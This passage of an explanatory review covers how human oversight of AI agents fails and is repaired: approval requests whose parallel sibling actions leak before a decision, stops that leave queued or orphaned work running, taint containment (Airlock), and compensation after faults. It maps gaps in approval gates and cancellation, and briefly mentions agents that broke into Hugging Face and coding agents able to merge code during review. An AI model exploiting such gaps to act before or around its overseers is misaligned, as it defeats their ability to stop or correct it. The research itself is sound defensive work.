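The last column concerns the third clause. LangGraph resumes a paused node by running it again from the beginning, as its documentation mentions. If the node charges a customer's card and then requests approval for something else, the approval triggers a second charge. The three frameworks without this problem keep a record of completed work.

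Khan's tests are easy to check because they need no language model, give the same result every time, and come with code. This reduces the caution that a preprint by one author would normally deserve. The results apply only to the versions he tested.

To find out which effects leak, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight nodes, one approval request, and one to three effects. LangGraph works in rounds called supersteps. All the ready nodes run together, and the next round begins only when they have finished.

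| Position of the effect | Went through during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the approval request, in the same superstep | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the approval request, in a later superstep | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the approval request | 0 of 363 |

The pause therefore held back only later supersteps. Within a superstep, LangGraph roughly follows the "all" rule. It returns control to the calling program only when each branch has finished or paused, and nobody can answer the approval request before then. The sibling's cancellation slack is negative, so even an operator who rejected the request instantly would be too late to stop the sibling. Khan varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, and the effect went through in all 20 runs at every length.

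In the bottom row, an effect placed behind its own approval request always waited. Khan writes that the leak violates the expectation that a gated action waits for the human, but by his own count such an action does wait if the approval request comes directly before it. In the example, the refund waits and the email leaks. This breaks the first clause only if the email counts as gated. The operator may think the approval covers the whole plan, while the framework applies it to a single branch.

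A sibling action can also undermine an approval that arrived in time, by changing the facts it was based on. In a banking test by Deng and colleagues, a person approved a transfer on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. After the approval but before the transfer, another authorised payment used up part of the money. Agno, the framework in this test, made the transfer anyway in all four such cases with each of the three models.

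### How often models run into it

A developer who builds a workflow with parallel branches creates siblings whatever the model does. In other systems, the model decides whether to call one tool at a time or several at once. Khan measured how often five models made a consequential call, such as a deletion or a refund, in the same turn as a harmless lookup. He wrote ten tasks and ran each 100 times per model. As a share of the runs in which the model made the consequential call, the rates were:

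- GPT-4o: 14%
- Llama 3.3 70B: 8%
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 4%
- Gemini 3.5 Flash: 2%
- DeepSeek V4 Flash: 0%

The averages combine tasks with very different rates. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75% of runs on a cleanup task but never on a transfer task, where Claude combined them in 34% of runs.

The service Khan used to reach the models also affected the results. He first used OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, and through it the Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama models almost never combined calls. Caution probably wasn't the reason, because when he removed the consequential tool and left only two harmless lookups, these three still combined them in none of 90 trials, while GPT-4o did so in 12 of 15. He therefore stopped treating the three models' results as evidence of how they behave and retested them through other services. The rates above for Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama come from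 the retests, in which Llama combined the calls in 90% of the cleanup runs where it made the consequential call.

Khan then connected live models to LangGraph, using the three tasks most likely to cause a leak.

| Model | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 (18%) |

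Whenever a model combined the calls, the effect went through during the pause. The test workflow guaranteed this by putting the approval request on one branch and the consequential effect on another. The 18% therefore measures how often these models combined calls on tasks chosen to encourage it, not how often approvals fail in practice. Putting the approval request directly before the consequential call would have prevented these leaks. GPT-4o produced similar numbers on two other frameworks, with 121 leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

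The pattern was much rarer on tasks that Khan didn't write. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests for a shop and an airline. The models often looked up several things at once but mostly made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a consequential call also contained a harmless lookup.

GPT-4o put two or more changes in the same turn in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential call. This is arguably worse, since approving or rejecting one change has no effect on the other. Claude never did this, but it had only 19 turns with a consequential call. Even if its true rate were 15%, a sample that small would show no cases about one time in twenty.

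The type of task seems to explain much of the difference. Khan also gave GPT-4o five jobs, each with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team. The model made both calls in the same turn in all 500 runs. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks also need at least two changes, although the agent often has to finish one before making the other.

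There is little evidence of harm outside the laboratory so far. Khan searched the frameworks' public bug reports and found 13 that directly describe failures of these controls. Five concern approval requests in parallel branches, but no user reported that a sibling action took effect while they were deciding. Users may not notice such leaks, or may blame the tool, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that leaks don't happen.

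A leak also does damage only if the overseer would have stopped the sibling. Suppose 2% of approval requests have a sibling that leaks, the operator rejects 5% of requests, and the two are independent. Then in one request in 1,000, the rejection comes too late to stop the sibling. A person who answers 20 requests a day would see this about once every seven weeks, and a company with 10,000 requests a day would see it about ten times a day.

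Several of the models in these experiments are old, especially GPT-4o, and newer ones may combine calls more or less often. Deng and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, but studied a different problem. In 300 tests where a person rejected an action, the models never carried it out. Current models therefore seem quite reliable at obeying a rejection that reaches them in time, so the timing of the surrounding software matters more.

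### Wait, leak or ask permission

Khan argues that a framework has only three possibilities when an approval request and an effect are siblings. The argument has two premises:

1. Two or more branches of a step can run at the same time, and each can commit its effects before the step ends.
2. An approval request suspends only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the framework has returned control to the calling program.

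A sibling's effect, such as the email about the refund, can go out before the decision if nothing makes it wait, which is a leak. If the step's own schedule makes it wait, the email's branch no longer runs in parallel with the approval. If something outside the schedule makes it wait, every effect has to pass through an *admission point*, a component that checks whether the effect may go ahead.

The argument is hard to refute because its three cases are defined to cover every possibility. But Khan goes too far in concluding that, without any enforced order, the effect comes before the decision. A slow email might happen to go out after a fast decision, so his premises show only that a leak is possible in any given run. This weaker conclusion hardly helps an overseer, who can't rely on the email being slow.

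The argument also doesn't show which of the three options is best. Waiting is simpler than it may sound, because only branches with effects need to wait and lookups can continue. LangGraph developers can already make the other effects wait by placing them behind the approval request. In Khan's test, none of the 363 effects placed there leaked. Where the model chooses the calls, the developer can allow only one per turn, as τ-bench's standard agent does by discarding every call after the first.

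The harm from waiting depends on how many unrelated effects the decision delays. If the operator takes ten minutes to approve agent C's payment, agents A and B lose ten minutes each. That delay is minor for one product release, but an agent that requests approval every few minutes would spend most of its time waiting. An admission point avoids this by delaying only the effects that need a decision.

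### Could the frameworks fix this themselves?

Khan says that the trichotomy doesn't prevent a framework from having its own admission point. Some frameworks already handle other parts of the contract well. Three don't repeat completed work after a pause, and the OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow timeouts on tools it can't interrupt. LangGraph's maintainers were also working on approval requests in parallel branches. They had merged a partial fix and closed three related bugs in January 2026, but the general problem was still open when Khan wrote.

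In a small example of such a repair, Deng and colleagues changed how CrewAI tracks waiting branches after a pause. All 672 approved actions then went through, compared with half before.

Another option is to move to software built for reliability, such as Temporal, a workflow engine that records the result of each completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same kinds of tests on it. He shut down the process running the workflow while it waited for an approval, then had a new process rebuild the workflow from its recorded history. The new process did not repeat the effect from before the pause.

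The sibling leak still occurred in Temporal. While one branch waited for a person's decision, an effect in a parallel branch went through, and a later rejection came too late to stop it. This is consistent with Temporal's documentation, which doesn't suggest that waiting in one branch pauses the others. But a company that switched to Temporal to solve its approval problem would prevent repeated effects and still have this leak.

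Khan's case for a separate admission point is mainly practical. Without one, a company that uses several frameworks would have to fix each of them and make sure later versions preserve the fix. This is a good reason for such a company, but one with a single framework and a few sensitive tools may find it easier to rearrange its workflows.

### SoundGate

Khan's own admission point, SoundGate, is a separate program. The developer wraps each tool in about 20 lines of code that request permission from SoundGate before the tool acts. Each request identifies the run and gives the effect a name, such as "refund for order 17". SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

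1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect.

The name has to stay the same when a framework repeats a call. If each attempt gets a new name, SoundGate can't detect the duplicate. If two different refunds share a name, SoundGate wrongly rejects the second, which at least produces a visible error.

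None of these rules checks whether the run is paused. If nobody has marked the email as needing approval, SoundGate releases it while the refund waits, just as the framework would have done. SoundGate prevents the leak by making every marked effect wait for its own decision. To prevent the false promise to the customer, the company would also have to mark the email, giving the operator two requests to answer instead of one. This could become a serious burden with many parallel agents, and Khan's experiments don't measure it.

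In the 1,200 live runs, no effect leaked when it had to pass through SoundGate. Khan also tested whether SoundGate interferes with legitimate work, using 20 τ-bench conversations in which a program approved each change immediately. All 20 changes went through, with a typical delay of about a millisecond. A human approver would take seconds or minutes.

Khan checked SoundGate's logic with formal methods, which examine every possible sequence of events in a mathematical model of the program. He found and fixed a fault that ordinary testing had missed. If a rejection arrived after an effect had gone out, SoundGate recorded the effect as both released and rejected. The proofs cover a model of the program's core, and he used extensive tests to compare that model with the actual code.

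If SoundGate fails, the wrapped tools must not act, so an outage blocks every effect that SoundGate controls. SoundGate can't recall an effect once it has released it. Some actions commit in more than one stage. A card payment may first reserve the money and later collect it, and each stage needs its own request. If the operator approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the reservation remains until someone undoes it.

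### Effects that go around the gate

An admission point works only if every effect passes through it. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool acts without permission and nobody notices. Khan acknowledges this and proposes enforcing the rule through the operating system. He ran the tools in a closed network where they could reach only SoundGate. A forgotten tool then failed with an error the first time it tried to contact an outside service.

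This makes a leak that would have gone unnoticed show up as a fault, which is a considerable improvement. It doesn't cover effects that need no network, such as changing a file that another program reads, so those need other restrictions. Khan's closed-network tests also used scripted programs instead of live models. A working agent has to reach its language model and often the web, so a company would need to separate the agent from its tools or allow some connections that bypass SoundGate.

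A company can also control who holds the password or access key for an action. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose in *Guarded Commits* that only the component that checks approvals should have this credential, so an agent that skips the check can't perform the action. They point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically have access to the user's own credentials when they run commands. Such an agent could merge its code while a person was still reviewing it.

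Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open how to keep the credential away from the agent in existing software. They tested their approval records on 271,035 past cases from code review, translation and writing assistance. This test shows that the records are feasible, but not that the design stops a live agent.

A workflow may carry out an action even after a person rejects it. Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and compared what happened after "Approve" and "Reject" in 59 of them. Four carried out the rejected action. Three never checked the person's answer, so they sent a reply to a customer, queued a video or published a social media post either way. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the status as "Approved".

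## When a stop is complete

When the operator's stop takes effect at minute 7.5, all three agents in the product release halt. But agent C's payment will still go through at minute 30, and agent B's mail provider may still be retrying notices it couldn't deliver at first, so it would be inaccurate to tell the company that everything has stopped.

A stop is *complete* when no action begun before it can still produce an effect the stop was meant to prevent. This depends on which effects the overseer wanted to prevent. If the operator only wanted to save the old database, the stop is complete as soon as agent A halts. If the operator also wanted to prevent the payment, the stop is incomplete until minute 30.

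At minute 30 the money is gone, and the stop counts as complete only because there is nothing left to prevent, so a complete stop can still be a failure. A stop can also be complete while some agents are still working. Agent A could go on copying records into the new database, provided it can no longer delete the old one. The definition covers only work begun before the stop, so it would not have covered the tests that OpenAI resumed shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

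### Three signs that prove too little

An overseer can rarely inspect every machine, so in practice the claim that everything has stopped rests on signs. Three common ones are that a service has acknowledged the cancellation, that the agent's credential no longer works and that its process has exited. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an overseer sees all three and the work still goes ahead. It involves a queued message and a reservation. Suppose, for instance, that an agent is booking hotel rooms for a conference:

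1. The agent reserves 40 rooms with a booking service, which holds them without charging yet.
2. The agent puts a message in a queue, asking for the reservation to be confirmed. The queue saves the message to disk.
3. The operator cancels the task, and the agent's software acknowledges the cancellation.
4. The operator revokes the agent's access token, and the agent's process exits.
5. A worker program on another machine picks up the message and confirms the reservation. The company now has to pay for 40 rooms.

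Nobody lied to the operator. Each sign was accurate, but none of them covered the message in the queue.

| Sign | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | A service received the request or changed the task's status | Work that the task had already passed on continues |
| Credential revoked | The issuer no longer accepts that credential | Other credentials derived from it still work, and so do requests that a service has already accepted |
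| Process exited | One process has ended | Its messages, timers and remote tasks remain |

Asking every service whether it has any work left can fail too. One service may report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Both reports are true when made, but the message can still cause an effect.

Under the protocols that connect agents, an acknowledged cancellation does not guarantee that the work will stop. A2A guarantees only an attempt to cancel. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to outside tools and data. According to its specification, as quoted in *Airlock*, the receiver of a cancellation may ignore it and "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

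This wording is hard to improve on, because remote work may already have passed its commitment point when the stop request arrives. The error is reading the acknowledgement as a report that the work has ended. For an MCP task, Zhu and Wang would also want its final status, an account of every task it started or handed over, and a block where the effect would happen.

A complete stop is hard to build even within a single program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists "a stop that is true everywhere" among its 30 design decisions and recommends that builders address it early. The core requirement is that no new tool or request starts after the stop. The author's harness passed the tests for that requirement but failed the checklist item as a whole because it did not meet at least one of the item's other requirements.

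### Orphans

The worker's confirmation of the hotel rooms is an orphan because it continues after the run that started it has been cancelled. The term goes back to *Remote Procedure Call* (Nelson, 1981), a doctoral thesis. In a remote procedure call, a program on one machine has another machine do some work and waits for the result. If the first machine crashes, the second may carry on for a caller that no longer exists. The orphaned work wastes resources and may read data that is no longer consistent.

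Textbooks usually trace three remedies to Nelson:

| Remedy | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extermination | The caller records each call before making it. After a restart, it goes through the record and has the surviving work killed. | The caller restarts, the record survives the crash, and the caller can reach every machine involved |
| Reincarnation | The restarted machine announces a new epoch, and the other machines kill the work it began in an earlier one. | The announcement gets through, and the old work is worthless |
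| Expiration | Each call may run for a fixed time and has to ask for more. After a crash, the caller waits for that time to pass. | Clocks run at similar speeds, and someone has chosen a suitable time limit |

Exterminating leftover remote calls requires careful bookkeeping. According to a comment in the program code of *Remote Procedure Call*, the system adds the destination machine to a list before starting each call, so that it can find the work again. The system keeps this list itself, which matters for an overseer of AI agents because a faulty agent can't be trusted to remember everything it has started.

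In the hotel example, a list of the agent's contacts would lead the overseer to the queue but not to the worker, so the queue would need its own list. Reincarnation would help if the worker checked each message's epoch before acting on it. Expiration would help if the message carried a time limit and the worker picked it up after that limit, but if the worker picked it up sooner, the company would still have the 40 rooms.

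*Rajdoot* (Panzieri and Shrivastava, 1988) describes a later remote-call system that also detects and kills orphans. But killing an orphan can create new problems, because the orphan may have locked a file that other programs need or queued a message of its own.

### Why killing every descendant stops too much

Suppose the worker also confirms rooms for a second conference, which another manager has approved. An overseer who kills everything the first agent started, including the worker, also stops the second booking. Plain reincarnation has the same problem, so a gentler version first looks for the owner of each piece of work and kills only work whose owner it cannot find.

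A worker that is left running, however, might complete the cancelled booking with the permission it holds for the other one. Zhu and Wang therefore trace each piece of work back to the original grant of authority it relies on, which they call its *root*. Stopping the work for the first conference means retiring its root, and work that relies on another root continues.

Some work has more than one source of authority. If either of two managers can approve a booking and both have, the booking can continue if one approval is withdrawn. The system then has to switch the booking explicitly to the other approval, in a single step and without enlarging it. If the company's rules require both approvals, the booking ends when either one is withdrawn.

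Their protocol has six steps:

1. A central ledger retires the root, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. The system finds all the work that currently relies on that root.
3. Every service that could produce a protected effect installs a *fence*, which rejects any later attempt that relies on the retired root.
4. The services account for all of this work and for every message between them. Each message must have exactly one recorded outcome: accepted, rejected or expired.
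5. Each service signs a report, which lists what it accepted under the retired root before its fence was up.
6. A checker compares the reports and returns one of three verdicts: *quiescent*, *not quiescent* or *indeterminate*. If a service doesn't reply, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the overseer waits.

Zhu and Wang call the state that qualifies for the first verdict *root-scoped quiescence*. In the hotel example, the booking service's fence would reject the worker's confirmation even if the message were still in the queue. If the confirmation arrived after the ledger retired the root but before the fence was up, it would go through, and the service would have to list it.

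Root-scoped quiescence is therefore slightly weaker than a complete stop. In the product release, the bank accepted agent C's payment before any fence was in place. Zhu and Wang treat the later transfer as part of that earlier commitment, so the checker could return "quiescent" at minute 10, twenty minutes before the money moves. An overseer who reads the verdict but not the list would miss the payment.

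To test the protocol, Zhu and Wang had a worker process schedule an effect before the stop and try to carry it out afterwards. With cancellation alone, the effect went through in both cases they ran. It also went through in the one case where they retired the root but installed no fence. With the fence, the service rejected the effect in both cases, and also did so after a restart and when a process used outdated data.

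These cases are among 17 for which Zhu and Wang specified the expected outcomes in advance, and all 17 came out as expected. The effects were harmless records on a local machine, and no outside service took part. The test is good evidence that the fence makes the difference, but it doesn't show how many real services could install one. If a service offers neither a fence nor a full account of what it has accepted, the protocol can never confirm that the work has stopped.

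### Effect closure

A similar gap can open inside a single service. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, argues that the authority behind a permission has ended only when two conditions hold:

- Nobody can obtain a new authorization under it.
- No authorization already issued can still reach an effect that the application rejects.

The second condition is *effect closure*. An authorization here is the approval of one request or piece of work. The *effect frontier* is Santos-Grueiro's term for the last moment when someone can prevent the effect, and it corresponds to the commitment point.

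Effect closure allows work to continue if its result is acceptable. For example, a request to merge new code into a project may continue if it can merge only the version that a reviewer approved. Santos-Grueiro uses "quiescence" for the stricter state in which the authorized work can no longer produce any effect, which differs from the word's meaning in Zhu and Wang's protocol.

Santos-Grueiro examined six paths from an authorization to an effect in four widely used systems. One of these systems is Kafka, which stores streams of records for other programs to read. Kafka runs on several servers, called brokers, and each broker checks requests against its own copy of the permissions. The path runs as follows:

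1. A program asks to write a record. A broker checks the program's permission and approves the request. Santos-Grueiro pauses the request at this point.
2. An administrator deletes the permission, and Kafka reports that the deletion is complete.
3. A broker with an outdated copy can still approve new requests. In a separate series of ten trials, such a broker let the forbidden record through every time. The administrator therefore waits until every broker has applied the deletion.
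4. No broker now approves new requests from the program, so the first condition holds.
5. Santos-Grueiro releases the paused request. The broker writes the record, because it checked the permission in step 1 and doesn't check it again.

Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka ended at step 4. It correctly showed that every broker had applied the deletion, but it left out the route from an approved request to the written record. A formal proof can have the same weakness if it does not extend to the effect.

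The repair is a gate that tracks each approved request until the broker has written it. After a revocation, the gate refuses new requests and reports success only when the older ones have finished. In ten trials, no forbidden record appeared after the gate reported success. The gate doesn't recall requests that were already approved, so a revocation still comes too late to prevent those writes.

The median wait from the deletion to the confirmed closure was 18.6 milliseconds once the brokers' information was up to date. In 120 trials with a stalled request, the gate kept waiting while unrelated writes continued. The full version covers one program and one stream on a fixed set of brokers, and it reduced the number of records the test system could handle by 15% to 19%.

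Another of the six paths shows that work can continue even when the queue is empty. In the messaging system NATS, Santos-Grueiro deleted the stored messages after a program had received one. The relevant counters all read zero, but the program still published its result in all 30 trials. Waiting for the program to finish before reporting success fixed the problem.

Santos-Grueiro chose the six paths for their variety, so they don't show how common such gaps are. One person also wrote both the models and the tests. Machine-checked proofs support the reasoning from each model, but they can't reveal a path that the model leaves out.

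### When other agents have read the bad output

In all these cases, the work to be stopped depends on a particular task or permission. But a fault can also spread to agents that have their own valid permissions. If agent A in the product release saved wrong customer addresses to a shared file and agent B read it, halting A would not stop B from using the addresses. Unlike the sibling leak, this can happen without an approval request if one agent relies on what another has written.

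*Airlock*, a preprint by researchers at Imperial College London, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, presents a system for this problem. A program on every machine relays the agents' messages and outside actions and records what each agent has read. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock marks it as tainted, along with everything that later used it, directly or indirectly. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the agent received as used.

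One test ran a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplied a schedule once, at the start, and it contained an error. An assistant read the schedule, then answered a user request about every two seconds, switching a desk lamp for 30% of them. Its memory carried over from one answer to the next, so it kept the error. A third agent controlled other devices and never read the schedule.

The late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started. In a typical run without containment, 15 of the 81 tasks were tainted by then and the assistant had carried out 7 wrong lamp commands. Another 13 wrong commands were still preventable, and the first came 7.6 seconds after the alert. The table shows what different controls achieved after the late alert, averaged over five runs.

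| Control | Wrong lamp commands | Commands by the unaffected agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's outgoing connections | 11 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule did nothing because the assistant had already read it. Clearing a queue of pending commands would not have helped much in the preprint's other workflows, where agents had issued the command for only 1 of 76 preventable effects when the alert came. The other 75 would come from work that hadn't started.

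Airlock has two settings. *Full quarantine* pauses every tainted agent and blocks its output. The *optimized cut* blocks only selected routes to the effects the operator wants to prevent. In the smart home, it took away the assistant's permission to control devices but let it keep talking. The assistant then gave about 33 answers based on the faulty schedule. The stop still counted as successful because the researchers had not listed answers among the effects to prevent. An operator who wanted to prevent those answers would have had to list them beforehand.

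### Cancelling one agent or all of them

The researchers then ran the same work with the same faults under Airlock and under the controls of two existing systems, A2A and LangGraph. A run counted as clean if no tainted action reached a protected target after the alert. The second column gives the median share of at-risk healthy work that survived without being repeated.

| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept |
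|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block its output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel every task | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent failed in 30 runs because other agents had already read its output. Cancelling everything worked, but all the healthy work was lost. Returning to a checkpoint let LangGraph finish the work eventually, but it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions.

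The comparison favours Airlock in one respect, since every alert gave the true source of the fault and only Airlock had a record of who had read what. The result is therefore mainly evidence for keeping such a record, and weaker evidence of how well A2A and LangGraph cancel work. The agents were also simple programs that followed fixed plans.

In a further test, language models, including GPT 6.1 sol and Opus 5.5, prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar with a false booking. In every run with the fault, the model that read the booking accepted it. Without containment, the agents then switched real lamps and posted announcements for the wrong meetings. With Airlock, no wrong command or announcement went through after the alert, and none of the 704 lamp commands it held back reached a lamp. When the fault affected the overall plan, the assistant answered none of the six user questions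 under full quarantine, but answered five correctly under the optimized cut.

Full quarantine and the optimized cut kept similar amounts of healthy work in most of the fixed workflows. But when tainted agents took undeclared actions and started new tasks at the highest rate tested, full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work, while the optimized cut kept all of it.

### Choosing cuts that arrive in time

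When *Airlock* chooses where to cut, it counts a control only if

t + β + L < d.

Here t is the current time, β is an allowance of 50 milliseconds for planning, L is the expected delay until the control works at its site, and d is the earliest time the effect could happen. This comparison is the same as the one between oversight lag and cancellation slack, except that it starts at the alert and Airlock makes it separately for every possible cut.

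With the usual L of 400 milliseconds, a control needs at least 450 milliseconds before the command is due. The first preventable lamp command was 7.6 seconds away, so there was plenty of time. For a command due in 300 milliseconds, Airlock would have to find a control elsewhere that works sooner, or place a broader hold that might be too late. Among the sets of controls that arrive in time and block every route to a protected effect, it picks the one expected to disrupt healthy work least.

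The slowest commands to the busiest site took more than five times the expected delay, so Airlock doesn't rely on its plan to decide that a stop is complete. It waits until each site has confirmed its block and the central coordinator has read that site's log up to the confirmation. It then checks whether any tainted work can still reach a protected effect. It declares the fault contained only if none can, and then lifts the holds it no longer needs.

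In the main tests, containment took a median of 0.18 seconds from the alert, and at most 0.55 seconds in nine runs out of ten. The researchers found no tainted effects after containment in the 279 runs they audited, and they prove that none can occur if the system's assumptions hold. The proof doesn't rule out tainted effects between the alert and containment.

The researchers also added delays to the control commands. Median containment time was 1.15 seconds with a 1-second delay and 6.17 seconds with a 4-second delay. The optimized cut let no tainted effects through in these tests. A version that ignored deadlines let one through in one of 12 runs at the 4-second delay, because it relied on a block that arrived too late. This failure was expected, but a single run is weak evidence for how much the deadline rule helps.

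### Sixty-three agents

All these results come from small groups, mostly of three to nine agents. The researchers also tried a 63-agent workflow, spread over 16, 32 or 63 simulated sites on two physical machines.

| Sites | Runs | Clean after the alert | Contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 32 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 63 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Sites typically confirmed stop commands within 40 milliseconds. But a single coordinator had to read every site's log, and at 63 sites the logs typically reached it about 50 to 90 seconds late (the preprint's text and table give different figures). Agents could read a tainted output and act on it before the log of that read reached the coordinator.

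Airlock at least detected the problem. It never reported the fault as contained, and it released no holds while the work was running. An overseer would have known the stop was incomplete, although that would not have prevented the effects. The researchers suggest dividing the coordinator's work among several machines but have not yet tested this.

The failure also weakens the simulation evidence. *Airlock* reports more than 24,000 simulated runs, but the simulator assumes that the coordinator sees every log entry at once. It predicted that every run at 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten real runs at that size were. The simulations therefore can't show that the method works for large groups of agents. The researchers did write down their predictions before each experiment, and they list the ones that failed, including this one.

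Several assumptions limit the results even for small groups:

- Every message and outside action has to pass through Airlock's programs. It can't see two agents exchanging information by another route.
- The agents may be faulty, but they must not try to get around the controls.
- The machines may crash or lose contact, but their logs must be truthful.
- The alert has to name the real source of the fault.

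The researchers tested the last assumption by reporting only a symptom, such as a wrong result at a later step. When Airlock started from the symptom, 27 of 36 runs were clean. The other nine all used a workflow in which the faulty plan had also reached other branches. Airlock's built-in detectors can raise some alerts without a report, and they caught 35 of 36 faults in which agents exceeded their permissions or allotted time. They don't check whether a schedule or calendar entry is correct.

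Airlock also leaves the agents' memories unchanged. After the late alert in the smart home, the assistant gave no correct answers under any of the controls, because the faulty schedule was already in its memory. Containment kept it from switching the lamp, but only restoring an earlier memory or correcting the current one could fix its answers.

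## Rollback and compensation when others have already acted

Even after a complete stop, the operator has repairs to make. When the agents halt at minute 7.5, the new database is partly filled, 4,500 customers have received a false notice, and a payment is on its way. Other people have also started to rely on what the agents did. Suppose 300 customers who read the notice have already placed orders in the new database.

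### Restoring a state or counteracting an action

Suppose a bank account holds £200 and an agent credits £100 to it by mistake. The customer then pays in £50, which brings the balance to £350. The bank can repair the balance in two ways:

- *Rollback*: the bank restores the recorded balance of £200. This removes the mistaken credit, but also the customer's deposit.
- *Compensation*: the bank makes a new entry that subtracts £100. The balance is then £250, and the statement shows the credit, the deposit and the correction.

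Rollback restores a recorded state and discards whatever happened after it, while compensation corrects the present state and requires a description of what went wrong. If nobody else had touched the account, both methods would have left a balance of £200. Their results differ only when someone else acts between the fault and the repair, which becomes more likely as the oversight lag grows.

### Sagas

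Sagas came from a problem with locks. A long database transaction keeps other transactions away from the records it uses, so short jobs may wait hours for a long one. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting the long transaction into shorter ones:

1. The designer divides the task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which is a transaction of its own.
2. For each step that the system may have to reverse, the designer writes a compensating transaction, C₁ for T₁ and so on.
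3. The system runs the steps. Each one commits as soon as it finishes and releases its locks, so other transactions can use its results.
4. If a step fails, the system undoes the unfinished step and runs the compensating transactions for the earlier ones, usually in reverse order.

The system guarantees one of two sequences. Either the whole task succeeds, as T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, or it stops after some step j and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, which gives T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁. If a program books a flight and then a hotel but can't hire a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

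Two-phase commit would hold all three bookings open until each company was ready. A saga avoids this wait, but other people can see the flight booking before the program cancels it. By then, the airline may have told another customer that the plane was full.

Sagas also compensate when a step fails, whereas an overseer often discovers that every step worked as programmed but the task should never have run. By then the saga has finished, and nothing in it triggers compensation. The overseer needs a way to start compensation afterwards, and a compensating action for the last step, which an ordinary saga doesn't require.

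### When a compensating action succeeds

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) calls a transaction "committed erroneously" if the system had no reason to object to it but someone later finds a reason outside the system. The paper examines what a compensating transaction should achieve if other transactions have already used the erroneous transaction's results.

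Let T be the erroneous transaction, CT its compensating transaction and dep(T) the transactions that read what T wrote. Let S be the state of the database at the start. The actual history X contains all of them, while a hypothetical history Y contains only dep(T). The compensation is *sound* if

X(S) = Y(S) for some such Y.

The database must end up in a state it could have reached if T had never happened and the others had run without it. In the bank example, the correction is sound because it produces £250, as the deposit alone would have.

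Korth and colleagues prove that CT, the compensation for a transaction T, is sound if its operations *commute* with those of the transactions that depend on T, meaning that their order makes no difference. CT can then be moved back through the history, past each dependent operation, until it directly follows T. They require that T and CT cancel out when CT runs immediately after T, so only the dependent transactions are left.

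If a bank mistakenly credits £100 to an account, it can still correct the error by subtracting £100 after a later £50 deposit, because the deposit and the correction commute (their order doesn't affect the final balance). Interest doesn't commute with the correction. If the error raises the balance from £200 to £300 and the bank pays 10% interest before discovering it, the balance rises to £330, and subtracting £100 leaves £230 instead of the correct £220. The bank could subtract £110 instead, but only if it knows that it paid interest in between.

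The argument also works only if the dependent transactions carry out the same operations whether or not T happened. Korth and colleagues give an example where this fails. A mistaken booking takes the last five seats on a 100-seat flight, so the airline refuses a customer who wants three.

| | Seats booked | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 10 |
| After the mistaken booking of five seats | 100 | 10 |
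| After another customer asks for three | 100 | 11 |
| After the airline cancels the mistaken booking | 95 | 11 |
| If the mistaken booking had never happened | 98 | 10 |

The compensation isn't sound because the airline ends with 95 booked seats instead of 98. Korth and colleagues still find the outcome intuitively acceptable. They define weaker criteria under which the actual and hypothetical outcomes need only share some desired property, such as having no more bookings than seats. Both outcomes have that property, but the second customer still has no flight, and whoever chooses the property decides whether the criterion takes that into account.

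AI agents are a hard case for the theorem because much of what they do depends on what they have read. An agent that finds the flight full may book a train, change a meeting and write to the people attending. Cancelling the mistaken booking does not undo any of these actions.

A compensating transaction can do more than reverse the original. Korth and colleagues mention that a cancellation may also move passengers from the waiting list to the free seats. In their example of a customer returning goods, the shop has to decide whether to give store credit or a refund, and whether to cancel the replacement stock it ordered from its supplier. No general rule settles these choices, so someone has to make them for each kind of action.

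### Cascading rollback

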